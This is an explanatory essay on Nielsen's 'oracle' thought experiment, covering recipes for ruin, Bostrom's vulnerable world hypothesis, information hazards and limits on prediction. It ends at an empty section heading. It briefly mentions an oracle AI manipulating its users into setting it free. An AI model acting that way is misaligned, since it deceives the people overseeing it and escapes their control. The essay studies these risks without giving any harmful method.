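# Could an AI That Knew All Possible Science Reveal Dangerous Technologies?

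## What is the oracle thought experiment?

The physicist Michael Nielsen posed the oracle thought experiment, a question about where scientific progress leads, in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), a talk for a workshop in San Francisco that November. Suppose you could consult an advisor who understood all of science and technology, including everything anyone might discover in the future. The advisor could help people make many wonderful things, but might also help them make dangerous ones. Nielsen wondered whether some of these would be "both catastrophically dangerous and inherently ungovernable", and if so, how anyone could prevent them.

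Nielsen had spent most of his career trying to speed up science. He had long believed that science does more good than harm, so societies should pursue it hard and ban only particular bad applications, such as leaded gasoline. By late 2023 he doubted this, because some technologies might be "ungovernable". Societies usually deal with a dangerous technology after it has begun to do damage. For example, governments adopted the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol after chemicals had thinned the ozone layer. Nielsen argues that the response grows with the threat, and that this has worked tolerably well. He does not see how it could work for a very powerful technology that individuals can easily make. There might be no small early accident to learn from and no short list of factories to regulate.

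He had published an earlier version two months before, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), in which the oracle is asked what he calls doomsday questions. One asks for an easy recipe that a bright teenager with $10,000 could follow to build a world-destroying device in a month, without arousing any security concerns. Another asks for the lowest price at which this is possible, so the answer is an amount rather than a yes or no.

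Arguments about superintelligence (an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) tend to stall when one side credits the machine with godlike powers and the other refuses to. In these notes, Nielsen uses the oracle to get around this by separating two questions. He first asks whether a recipe for catastrophe exists at all. The answer depends on physics and on what people can already do, and the question would be fair even if nobody had ever built a computer. He then asks whether an AI could discover the recipe.

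### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls what the oracle might reveal a "recipe for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives his fullest definition of the term, as a set of instructions so simple and cheap that one person or a small group with only ordinary schooling and means could follow them and do catastrophic damage to humanity.

Familiar weapons meet only part of this definition. A hydrogen bomb is catastrophic, but building one takes the resources of a state. A gun is cheap and simple, but it does far less damage. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, a terrible attack that did not threaten humanity. A recipe for ruin would be as catastrophic as the bomb and as accessible as the gun. Nielsen thinks that nobody knows of one today, but that someone will probably discover one if science continues under its present institutions.

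The definition is loose about what counts as "catastrophic" and about the setting in which a recipe would be used. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen suggests a threshold of human extinction or the death of more than 90 per cent of people. His earlier *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) also counts "catastrophic world-changing damage". Those notes relate his idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that some level of technology will very probably devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. A lower threshold makes it easier to believe that such recipes exist. As for the setting, Nielsen first thought that the existence of such recipes followed from the laws of physics and the technology of the day, but later decided that it also depends on accidents of history. For example, a germ that kills one population can leave another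 unharmed because the second happens to be immune.

Nielsen pictures two curves that rise as understanding deepens. One shows how much good ordinary individuals and small groups can do with the technology available to them, and the other shows how much harm. A horizontal line marks the level at which the harm becomes catastrophic for humanity. The harm curve is below that line today. If it ever crosses the line, the crossing point is the discovery of a recipe for ruin. Superintelligence would make the harm curve suddenly steeper, so any crossing would come sooner.

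Nielsen calls this a heuristic model. It leaves open the disputed question of whether the curve ever reaches the line, because a curve can rise forever and still level off below it. The oracle lets us consider the far end of the graph without waiting to get there.

Nielsen thinks the curves rise together because they depend on the same knowledge. The deepest knowledge, he thinks, tends to be dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, because it makes the world easier to reshape in very general ways. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped lead to the transistor and many medical advances, and also to the hydrogen bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar argument about technology in general in 1955.

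### An honest oracle

AI safety researchers had used the word "oracle" for years before Nielsen did, to mean an AI system that answers questions but does not itself act in the world. They mainly feared that an oracle would manipulate its users, for instance by persuading them to set it free. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) mentions only in passing that the answers "might in themselves be dangerous".

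*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a current version of the oracle, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing any goals of its own. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives a formal argument that the right kind of training would rarely produce a dangerous system. "Honest" here means that the system's answers depend on its evidence, its starting assumptions and its design, and never on a preference about what happens after someone reads them. The design also includes a filter that withholds an answer when the predicted harm from releasing it is too high. But the safety argument covers only faults that arise within the predictor, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude the case in which people deliberately use an honest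 predictor to do harm.

That omitted case is Nielsen's. His oracle tells the truth and does what people ask of it, so the danger lies in what the answers say and in who is asking. An entirely obedient system could do great damage, Nielsen points out, if it served a Vladimir Putin or an Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that made and released the nerve gas sarin in the 1990s. (This is also the root of his criticism of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their makers intend.)

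*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show how much can depend on who is asking the oracle. A treasure is in one of two places, with even odds, and two players each choose one place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets everything. Otherwise each gets half. With no advice, each player's expected share is 1/2. If an oracle tells only one player, the defender, where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place while her rival guesses it half the time, so her expected share rises to (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. But if the oracle must give the same answer to everyone, both players go to the right place and each gets 1/2, so the defender gains nothing from the answer even though it is true and complete.

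Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result, which covers nearly all two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If an oracle's public advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his, provided that he can compute whatever she can and can solve systems of linear equations. This is because anyone who knows one side's best strategy can find the other side's by solving such a system.

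The theorem is narrower than its title might suggest. Many questions for an oracle are not contests. A cure for a disease, for example, need not leave anyone worse off. Mattsson and colleagues also find some contests in which a carefully chosen partial answer helps the defender without helping the attacker. But the theorem does show that an oracle that cannot tell its users apart cannot always help the well-meaning ones fully while giving the others no help.

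### When true answers do harm

This kind of danger is an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from false information, so it closely fits an oracle that never lies. Information hazards differ from dual use, which concerns the ends that knowledge can serve. Quantum mechanics is dual use, for example, but few people would call an introductory lecture on it a hazard.

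Several of Bostrom's distinctions bear on what an oracle could safely answer. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, even without the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible. Even the mildest of the doomsday questions, whether a recipe for ruin exists, therefore has no obviously safe answer if the truth is yes, because a hostile listener would learn that a search could succeed, even without any instructions. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a potent piece of knowledge that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must find the effective methods among countless others, and an oracle that merely ranked published methods by their destructiveness would do much of that searching for them.

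### Five conditions for catastrophe

A dangerous answer is still some way from a catastrophe. Five conditions must all hold:

1. The technology exists, in the sense that nature allows something simple, cheap and catastrophic.
2. An AI system can find it.
3. An answer is enough to build it, given the skills, materials and equipment that the person asking has or can get.
4. Someone willing to use it gets the answer.
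5. Defences fail, so that nobody stops the attempt and nothing contains the damage.

Nielsen's September 2023 notes contain a rougher version, as a list of hopes: that no such recipe exists, that a superintelligence could not develop one, that safeguards would keep people from learning it, and that nobody would want to use it or be able to. He has strong doubts about all of them.

It would be unwise to illustrate the chain with a real candidate for a recipe for ruin. The most persuasive evidence that such a recipe exists would be a working set of instructions, and, as Nielsen observes, producing them would create the danger. A safer example is a prankster who wants to turn every white rose in town purple the night before the flower show, and asks an oracle for a method that costs ten dollars and uses only what is in the kitchen.

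The prankster's plan to colour the roses overnight could fail in five ways. First, nothing in a kitchen may be able to colour a living petal that quickly, in which case the oracle can only reply that there is no such method. Second, a method may exist but depend on such an odd mixture that no AI system would find it without years of trials on real roses. Third, the oracle may have the mixture, but the prankster may spoil batch after batch because dyers learn by practice when to take the pan off the heat. Fourth, the method may be foolproof, but the only people who ever obtain it may be growers who like their roses white. Fifth, the prankster may get the method and brew the mixture, but the gardeners may have covered the flower beds. Any one of these obstacles would keep the roses white, even if the prankster faced none of the other four.

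Nielsen assumes that the oracle understands all possible science, so it has already found any recipes for ruin that exist. No actual AI system starts with that knowledge. Nielsen accepts that the gap between present human understanding and complete understanding is probably very large, and that even a superintelligence might not discover recipes for ruin for the foreseeable future. But his intuition is that they exist and that a superintelligence would find them.

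The chain can also be written as a product of probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(exists) × P(found) × P(buildable) × P(reaches a willing user) × P(defences fail)

If each step has an even chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that a single candidate technology passes all five is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. With twenty candidates, each with an independent 1 in 32 chance, the probability that at least one passes every step is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47 per cent. However, the steps are not independent of each other. An AI system able to discover a recipe for ruin would probably also be good at explaining it to a beginner, so the third condition is more likely once the second holds. The same system could also help people who work on defences, which would lower the overall probability.

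Nobody has measured any of these five numbers, and Nielsen distrusts reducing such questions to a "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. Whether nature permits a recipe for ruin is largely beyond anyone's control, but what people do beforehand greatly affects who gets the answer and what defences are in place.

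## Do technologies exist that are both easy to make and catastrophic?

The fullest treatment of this question is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

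An AI that understood all possible science would in effect know every possible technology. Whether any of them would be both easy to make and catastrophic depends on what is physically possible, and human history provides only indirect evidence about that.

### Easy nukes

In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

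Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, as he did in real life. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. Meanwhile physics would keep advancing until any inventive science student could work out the method.

Suppose Szilard and Albert Einstein then persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics. The government could not explain the ban without revealing the secret. Universities would have to close their physics departments, and the physicists they dismissed would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would tell their friends to show off what they knew. Even if nobody in the United States talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

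Restricting the materials instead would be hard, because civilization needs metal, a ban on glass would leave shards scattered across the landscape, and people would hide batteries before the police came for them. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. Even then, the survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return as soon as they relearned how to make glass and generators.

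None of this is evidence that a catastrophic weapon exists that is easy to make, and we now know that nuclear bombs are not. But in 1933 nobody knew how hard a nuclear bomb would be to build. The world escaped Bostrom's scenario because the uranium or plutonium a bomb needs is hard to produce, a physical fact that no government controlled.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Put loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which describes the world as it is now, has three features:

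- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
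- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. As a share of humanity, that death toll is more than twice that of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and output mostly recovered within a few years.

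Bostrom's threshold is far below Nielsen's threshold of 90 per cent dead or outright extinction. The world could therefore be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if no recipe for ruin exists in Nielsen's strictest sense. Bostrom chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic political change, and he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would be enough.

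Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, since people might leave the default condition in time.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
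|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A safe first strike |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Worse global warming |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off by accident | Surprising strangelets |

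Easy nukes are the closest of these to a recipe for ruin. How easy a technology must be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could make something in a year that kills billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

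An easily made technology could be catastrophic even if very few people were willing to use it to devastate civilization. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Reducing their number would not help much. Suppose the number of willing users needed to devastate civilization with a new technology could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then lowers the probability of devastation by only log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5 percentage points. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

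The other three examples do not require anyone so malicious. During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear alone could have led either side to attack. In the global warming example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C. In the strangelet example, a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the Earth. Physicists who have studied this possibility put the chance at practically zero, though their analysis could be wrong.

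An oracle would do most to bring about something like easy nukes, because the materials would be everywhere and a malicious person would lack only the method. A military could ask it how to find enemy submarines, but few governments could use the answer, and those governments already employ scientists to work on such problems. A company could ask for a cheaper industrial process and get one whose side effects build up over decades. The oracle could warn of those effects, but the process would still be profitable. An oracle that understood all of physics could help prevent accidents like the strangelets by telling experimenters beforehand whether their experiment was safe. An AI system with only partial understanding might make such accidents more likely if it led people to new experiments faster than they could check them.

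### Why Nielsen expects recipes for ruin

Bostrom leaves the question open, but Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls the discovery of recipes for ruin "very likely". He bases this mostly on cases in which something destructive was possible and capable people did not suspect it.

The atomic bomb is one example. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of inert material, each small enough for one person to carry. Nielsen points out that the idea of destroying a city this way sounds absurd to anyone who does not know about relativity, particle physics and how a branching process grows. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well, but he said, "as an expert in explosives", that the bomb would never go off.

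Nuclear weapons are hard to get mainly because fissile material is so difficult to make, not because of the energy in the explosion. One kiloton is a little over 4 trillion joules, or somewhat more than a million kilowatt-hours. Nielsen calculates that this much electricity costs around $50,000 at a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money, mostly because of the difficulty of making fissile material. If someone found an easy way to make fissile material, the main barrier would be gone.

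Another case is Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but the lithium-7 contributed even more energy. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A few years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and Nielsen is glad that the mistake was in the lithium calculation instead.

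These two cases show that experts can badly misjudge what nature allows, but not that a catastrophe can be easy to cause, because both bombs took the resources of a state. Nielsen therefore imagines a planet where it would be easy. The atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and the sand is made of magnesium grains thinly coated with magnesium oxide. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns so hot that it can strip the oxygen from carbon dioxide and keep burning. Anyone who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the fire might spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find the idea ridiculous until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial.

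Nielsen did only a few basic checks of the chemistry and says nobody should take the details as settled. Even if they are right, the example shows only that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, not how common such worlds are or whether ours is one.

### Would it already have happened?

Some people reply that if a catastrophe were so easy to cause, it would have happened by now. Nielsen considers this argument using the example of Ice-9, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. It would not need a large source of energy, because it only rearranges existing molecules. Water molecules have been jostling in the oceans for billions of years, so if a seed crystal of Ice-9 were possible, the argument goes, one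 would have formed by chance and the oceans would be solid.

Nielsen accepts that this makes an accidental Ice-9 unlikely in, say, the next thousand years. But it is weak evidence about whether someone could design one, because a random search through the possible arrangements of molecules is extremely slow. The oceans hold about 10^47 water molecules and have existed for about 10^17 seconds. If every molecule had taken part in a trillion new arrangements each second, about 10^76 arrangements would have occurred. A crystal with 100 parts, each of which can take ten positions, has 10^100 possible arrangements, so only about one in 10^24 of them would have occurred. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the arrangements that looked promising instead of searching at random.

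The argument from chance is much stronger when the process people worry about already happens in nature. Cosmic rays with more energy than any particle accelerator can produce have been hitting the Earth and Moon for billions of years, which is good evidence that accelerators will not destroy the planet. Some caution is still needed, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to observe the opposite result. Chance has also produced at least one catastrophe of roughly this kind. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the life then on Earth.

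Scientists have also searched deliberately for centuries without finding a recipe for ruin. This is evidence, but it supports only a limited conclusion. Suppose that people have made 1,000 major inventions, none of them a black ball, and that before the first one every possible frequency of black balls was equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next invention is a black ball is 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one among the next 1,000 is about 50 per cent. The starting assumption is arbitrary, and a different one would give different figures. Still, a clean record is more reassuring about the next invention than about the next thousand, and an AI system that sped up science would reach the next thousand sooner.

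### The environment and the order of invention

The calculation treats inventions as independent draws from an urn whose contents never change, which is the weakest part of the metaphor. Bostrom suggests several changes. The balls might have textures that hint at their colour. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn should be long and narrow, because some technologies have to come before others, so a society is unlikely to have both jet planes and flint axes. There should also be a crowd of people reaching in, all hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

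A deeper problem is that a ball can change colour while it is still in the urn. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, flame-resistant materials and building codes than in one made of wood and thatch. The order of invention also matters. In Nielsen's example, an effective missile shield would matter far more if it came before many countries had long-range missiles than after. Drawing a white ball, such as a broadly effective medicine, can turn some of the remaining black balls grey.

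He allows for exceptions, which he calls "dominant" recipes for ruin. These would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented. His example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He is more worried about tiny self-replicating machines that are easy to build and hard to stop. If dominant recipes exist, inventing things in a better order would not make them safe, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

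Even if every danger has a remedy, the remedies may not come in time. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers the objection that if a technology threatened civilization for thousands of years, someone would develop a defence. It replies that there may be a series of such technologies, each allowing many different attacks that need different defences. People could then be in danger almost all the time, even if they eventually defeated every threat.

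Nielsen now thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He also points out that the number of possible technologies grows exponentially as they combine, so people will only ever invent a tiny fraction of them. People could therefore keep drawing from the urn forever without drawing a black ball that is in it, provided that nobody has an oracle to ask about it.

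It also makes the oracle's task harder to define. A recipe that would have been catastrophic in 1950 might be harmless in 2050, or the other way round. To give a useful answer, the oracle would have to state which defences it is assuming.

### The sceptics' case

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), by the economist Robin Hanson, responds to a draft of Bostrom's paper. Hanson noted that Bostrom does not claim that the world is vulnerable. But many people in technology were saying that guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson doubted this because he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

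Hanson also worried about reasoning from extreme cases. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks the same may be true of policy based on very unlikely disasters. For every extreme scenario in which the world needs more government, someone can invent another in which too much government is the disaster. Weighing one against the other is very hard.

The writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *Myth of the Lone Villain* (The Technium, 2012; since updated to cover AI), proposing that one person's power to kill has not increased over time. Kelly asked weapons experts how many people a person could kill alone, and the answer was always in the hundreds, whether the weapon was old, such as fire or poison, or new, such as a machine gun or a drone. Teams do not seem to kill many more people per member. Nineteen hijackers killed about 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, or around 160 each, and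 fewer if one counts the planners and supporters. By Kelly's figures, the atomic bombs dropped on Japan killed between 100,000 and 400,000 people, but the Manhattan Project employed 130,000, which works out to about one to three deaths per worker.

Kelly gives a reason to expect this to continue. More powerful technologies need more people to build and run them, and the more people a killer needs, the more likely some are to refuse or resist. He admits that AI might one day replace the helpers, but adds that society could use the same AI to identify and block the attempt.

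In a post that Hanson quotes, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies global catastrophic risks, reported no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. He plotted an index of the theoretical killing power of weapons through history, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon had about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

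The security expert Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (Schneier on Security, 2017). He argues that statistics showing a decline in violence describe the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology. He thinks such a person's capabilities are growing exponentially. But he doesn't offer a data series either, so Hanson's challenge remains unanswered.

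The Cato Institute, an American think tank, more recently counted 208 attackers who killed 3,577 people in politically motivated attacks on US soil between 1975 and 2025. That is about 0.35 per cent of all murders in the country over those years. The attacks of 11 September account for more than four-fifths of the deaths, and the other attackers killed about three people each. Because a single day dominates the total, the figures are a poor guide to how deadly the worst attack could be.

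Lone attackers have become more prominent, and they carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over five years, according to *How lone actor attacks continue to change terror risk in the West* (Vision of Humanity). Studies of European cases also found that plots by one person were about three times as likely to lead to an attack as plots by two or more. This partly undercuts Kelly's point about helpers, because a person who needs none is harder to catch. But these figures measure how often attacks happen and don't show that each one has become deadlier. *Exponential growth in weapons lethality and the possibility of civic life* (The Incidental Economist) similarly reports that American mass shootings have become more frequent and killed more people overall, but that none has exceeded the death toll of the 2017 Las Vegas shooting.

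On this evidence, the sceptics are right that nobody has shown a steady rise in the damage one person can do. But past trends can fail to predict how much damage a new technology will make possible. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War weighed about 10 tonnes, so a chart of bomb sizes up to 1944 would not have predicted the Hiroshima bomb, which released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

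Kelly's ratio also counts everyone who developed the weapon, although a technology has to be developed only once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, but the plane that bombed Hiroshima had a crew of twelve. In Nielsen's thought experiment, the oracle has already done the development, and people only have to follow its instructions. Kelly's figures for the Manhattan Project do not measure how many people that would take.

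### The friendly world

Nielsen calls the opposing view the friendly world hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He deliberately made it stronger than a simple denial of Bostrom's hypothesis because he wanted a position that someone might actually hold. He thinks there is a continuum between the two hypotheses.

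Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals far more power, yet violence between people has declined and life has become safer. Nielsen suggests that what matters may be how much harm a person can do in practice, given laws, institutions and the habit of cooperation. That may have stayed roughly the same even as technology made individuals more powerful.

But this record comes from a period when any really destructive weapon needed a large organization, which governments can see and bargain with. It shows that institutions can keep up with growing power when the growth is gradual and visible, but a recipe for ruin would be neither. Nielsen has found that many technologists take the friendly world for granted and often don't want to discuss it. He thinks training explains much of the disagreement, because physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing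 effects and expect more of them, while economists have had less reason to develop that intuition.

### Why neither side can prove its case

Disputes between people with different intuitions usually end when someone produces decisive evidence. Nielsen identifies three "persuasion paradoxes" that make this difficult here. He developed them for the risk of extinction from superintelligence, but they apply to recipes for ruin in general.

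The best evidence that a recipe for ruin exists would be a working recipe, and filling in even a few of the missing steps makes the danger slightly greater. Responsible people therefore stay vague, and sceptics dismiss them for it. Scientists have sometimes described a hazard publicly before it existed, as some did with mirror bacteria, but they could do so because nobody was close to building it.

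The second is that a good enough argument tends to prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone in 1940 had shown convincingly that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. With no disaster to confirm it, the warning might later have looked exaggerated.

The third concerns what people can describe. If a human can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. Any list that people can draw up today therefore leaves out, by definition, the paths that only a superintelligence could find. A critic can show that every item on the list is harmless or easy to defend against without addressing the cases that worry Nielsen most.

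These obstacles hinder sceptics as much as believers. Nobody can show that an unspecified technology wouldn't work, and proving that no recipe for ruin exists would require surveying every technology that could ever exist. But the obstacles don't make the believers right, since someone who feared a recipe that did not exist would have the same excuses for not producing it. When Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could name the material and explain how the chain reaction would work. Nobody can yet do the same for a recipe for ruin, and anyone who could would have good reason to keep quiet.

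## Could any system know all possible science?

No real system could know everything that Nielsen's oracle knows, and mathematical proofs establish some of the limits. But most of what a real system could never know is of little use to someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

### Predicting future knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories that claimed to have found laws of historical development. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from his preface: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for doing so.

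Popper defended the crucial claim, the one about scientific knowledge, by arguing that if knowledge grows, people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Someone in 1957 who clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery, so it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this was not a logical proof, but he said he had a proof of a more specific claim, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published that proof in 1982.

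Popper's argument applies to a society that tries to forecast its own discoveries, but not to an outside advisor who already has the knowledge. If a visitor from the future had explained the internet to engineers in 1957, they would simply have learned about it early. The argument also applies to an AI system that has to make its discoveries itself. Such a system cannot list next year's discoveries today, because then it would already have made them, but the argument does not rule out its making them next year, or even next week.

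Popper also accepted predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. A recipe is a prediction of this kind: anyone who combines these ingredients in this way will get that result. An oracle could give a recipe without knowing whether people would ever have found it themselves.

### What no predictor can know

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were deterministic.

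Wolpert's proof covers anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls, which he calls an "inference device". Each device has a setup, which includes the question someone puts to it, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The setup and the answer are physical states of a brain or a machine, so each possible history of the universe determines them. A device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

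No device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" Answering "yes" would be wrong because the answer was not "no", and answering "no" would be wrong because it was. Every device therefore has something it cannot infer. A second device might infer it, but the two together count as one larger device, which also has something it cannot infer.

Two independent devices also cannot always infer each other's answers. Suppose Bob must say whether Alice is answering "yes", while Alice must say whether Bob is answering "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert concludes that in any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others.

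These results don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. They would hold in a finite universe, and for computers more powerful than any anyone knows how to build. They would hold even if the device gave its answer after the event, or if someone had programmed the correct answer into it beforehand.

Wolpert's theorems show that strict omniscience is impossible, but the proof works by asking a device about its own answers. Whether a compound is poisonous does not depend on what an oracle replies, and the theorems give no reason to think that an oracle could not find out. They matter more for questions about what people will do after they hear the answer. Someone determined to prove the oracle wrong could ask whether she will press a button, then do the opposite of what it predicts. This limit does not apply to all such predictions, because, as Wolpert points out, a forecast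 can sometimes account for its own effect on the listener.

### Calculations that take too long

Some questions have a definite answer that no computer can reliably reach. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a given computer program will ever stop. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* discusses this result alongside Wolpert's. Other answers may be computable but take too long to find. Nielsen suspects that even a superintelligence would struggle with some problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, a class that includes many technical design problems. This limit is less certain than Turing's, since nobody has proved that fast methods for all such problems are impossible.

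Chaos is a further obstacle. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ and doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable size Δ after

t = d × log₂(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as accurately would then keep the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. Even an oracle with superb instruments could not forecast the weather on a particular day many years ahead.

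A system may not need to know all possible science to be dangerous. A reply to the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that chaos limits prediction much more than it limits effective action. People cope with the weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A good pinball player can't calculate the ball's whole path, but she keeps it where she has some control. Destruction often requires even less precision, as when an arsonist starts a fire without knowing where each flame will go.

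### Facts that someone has to observe

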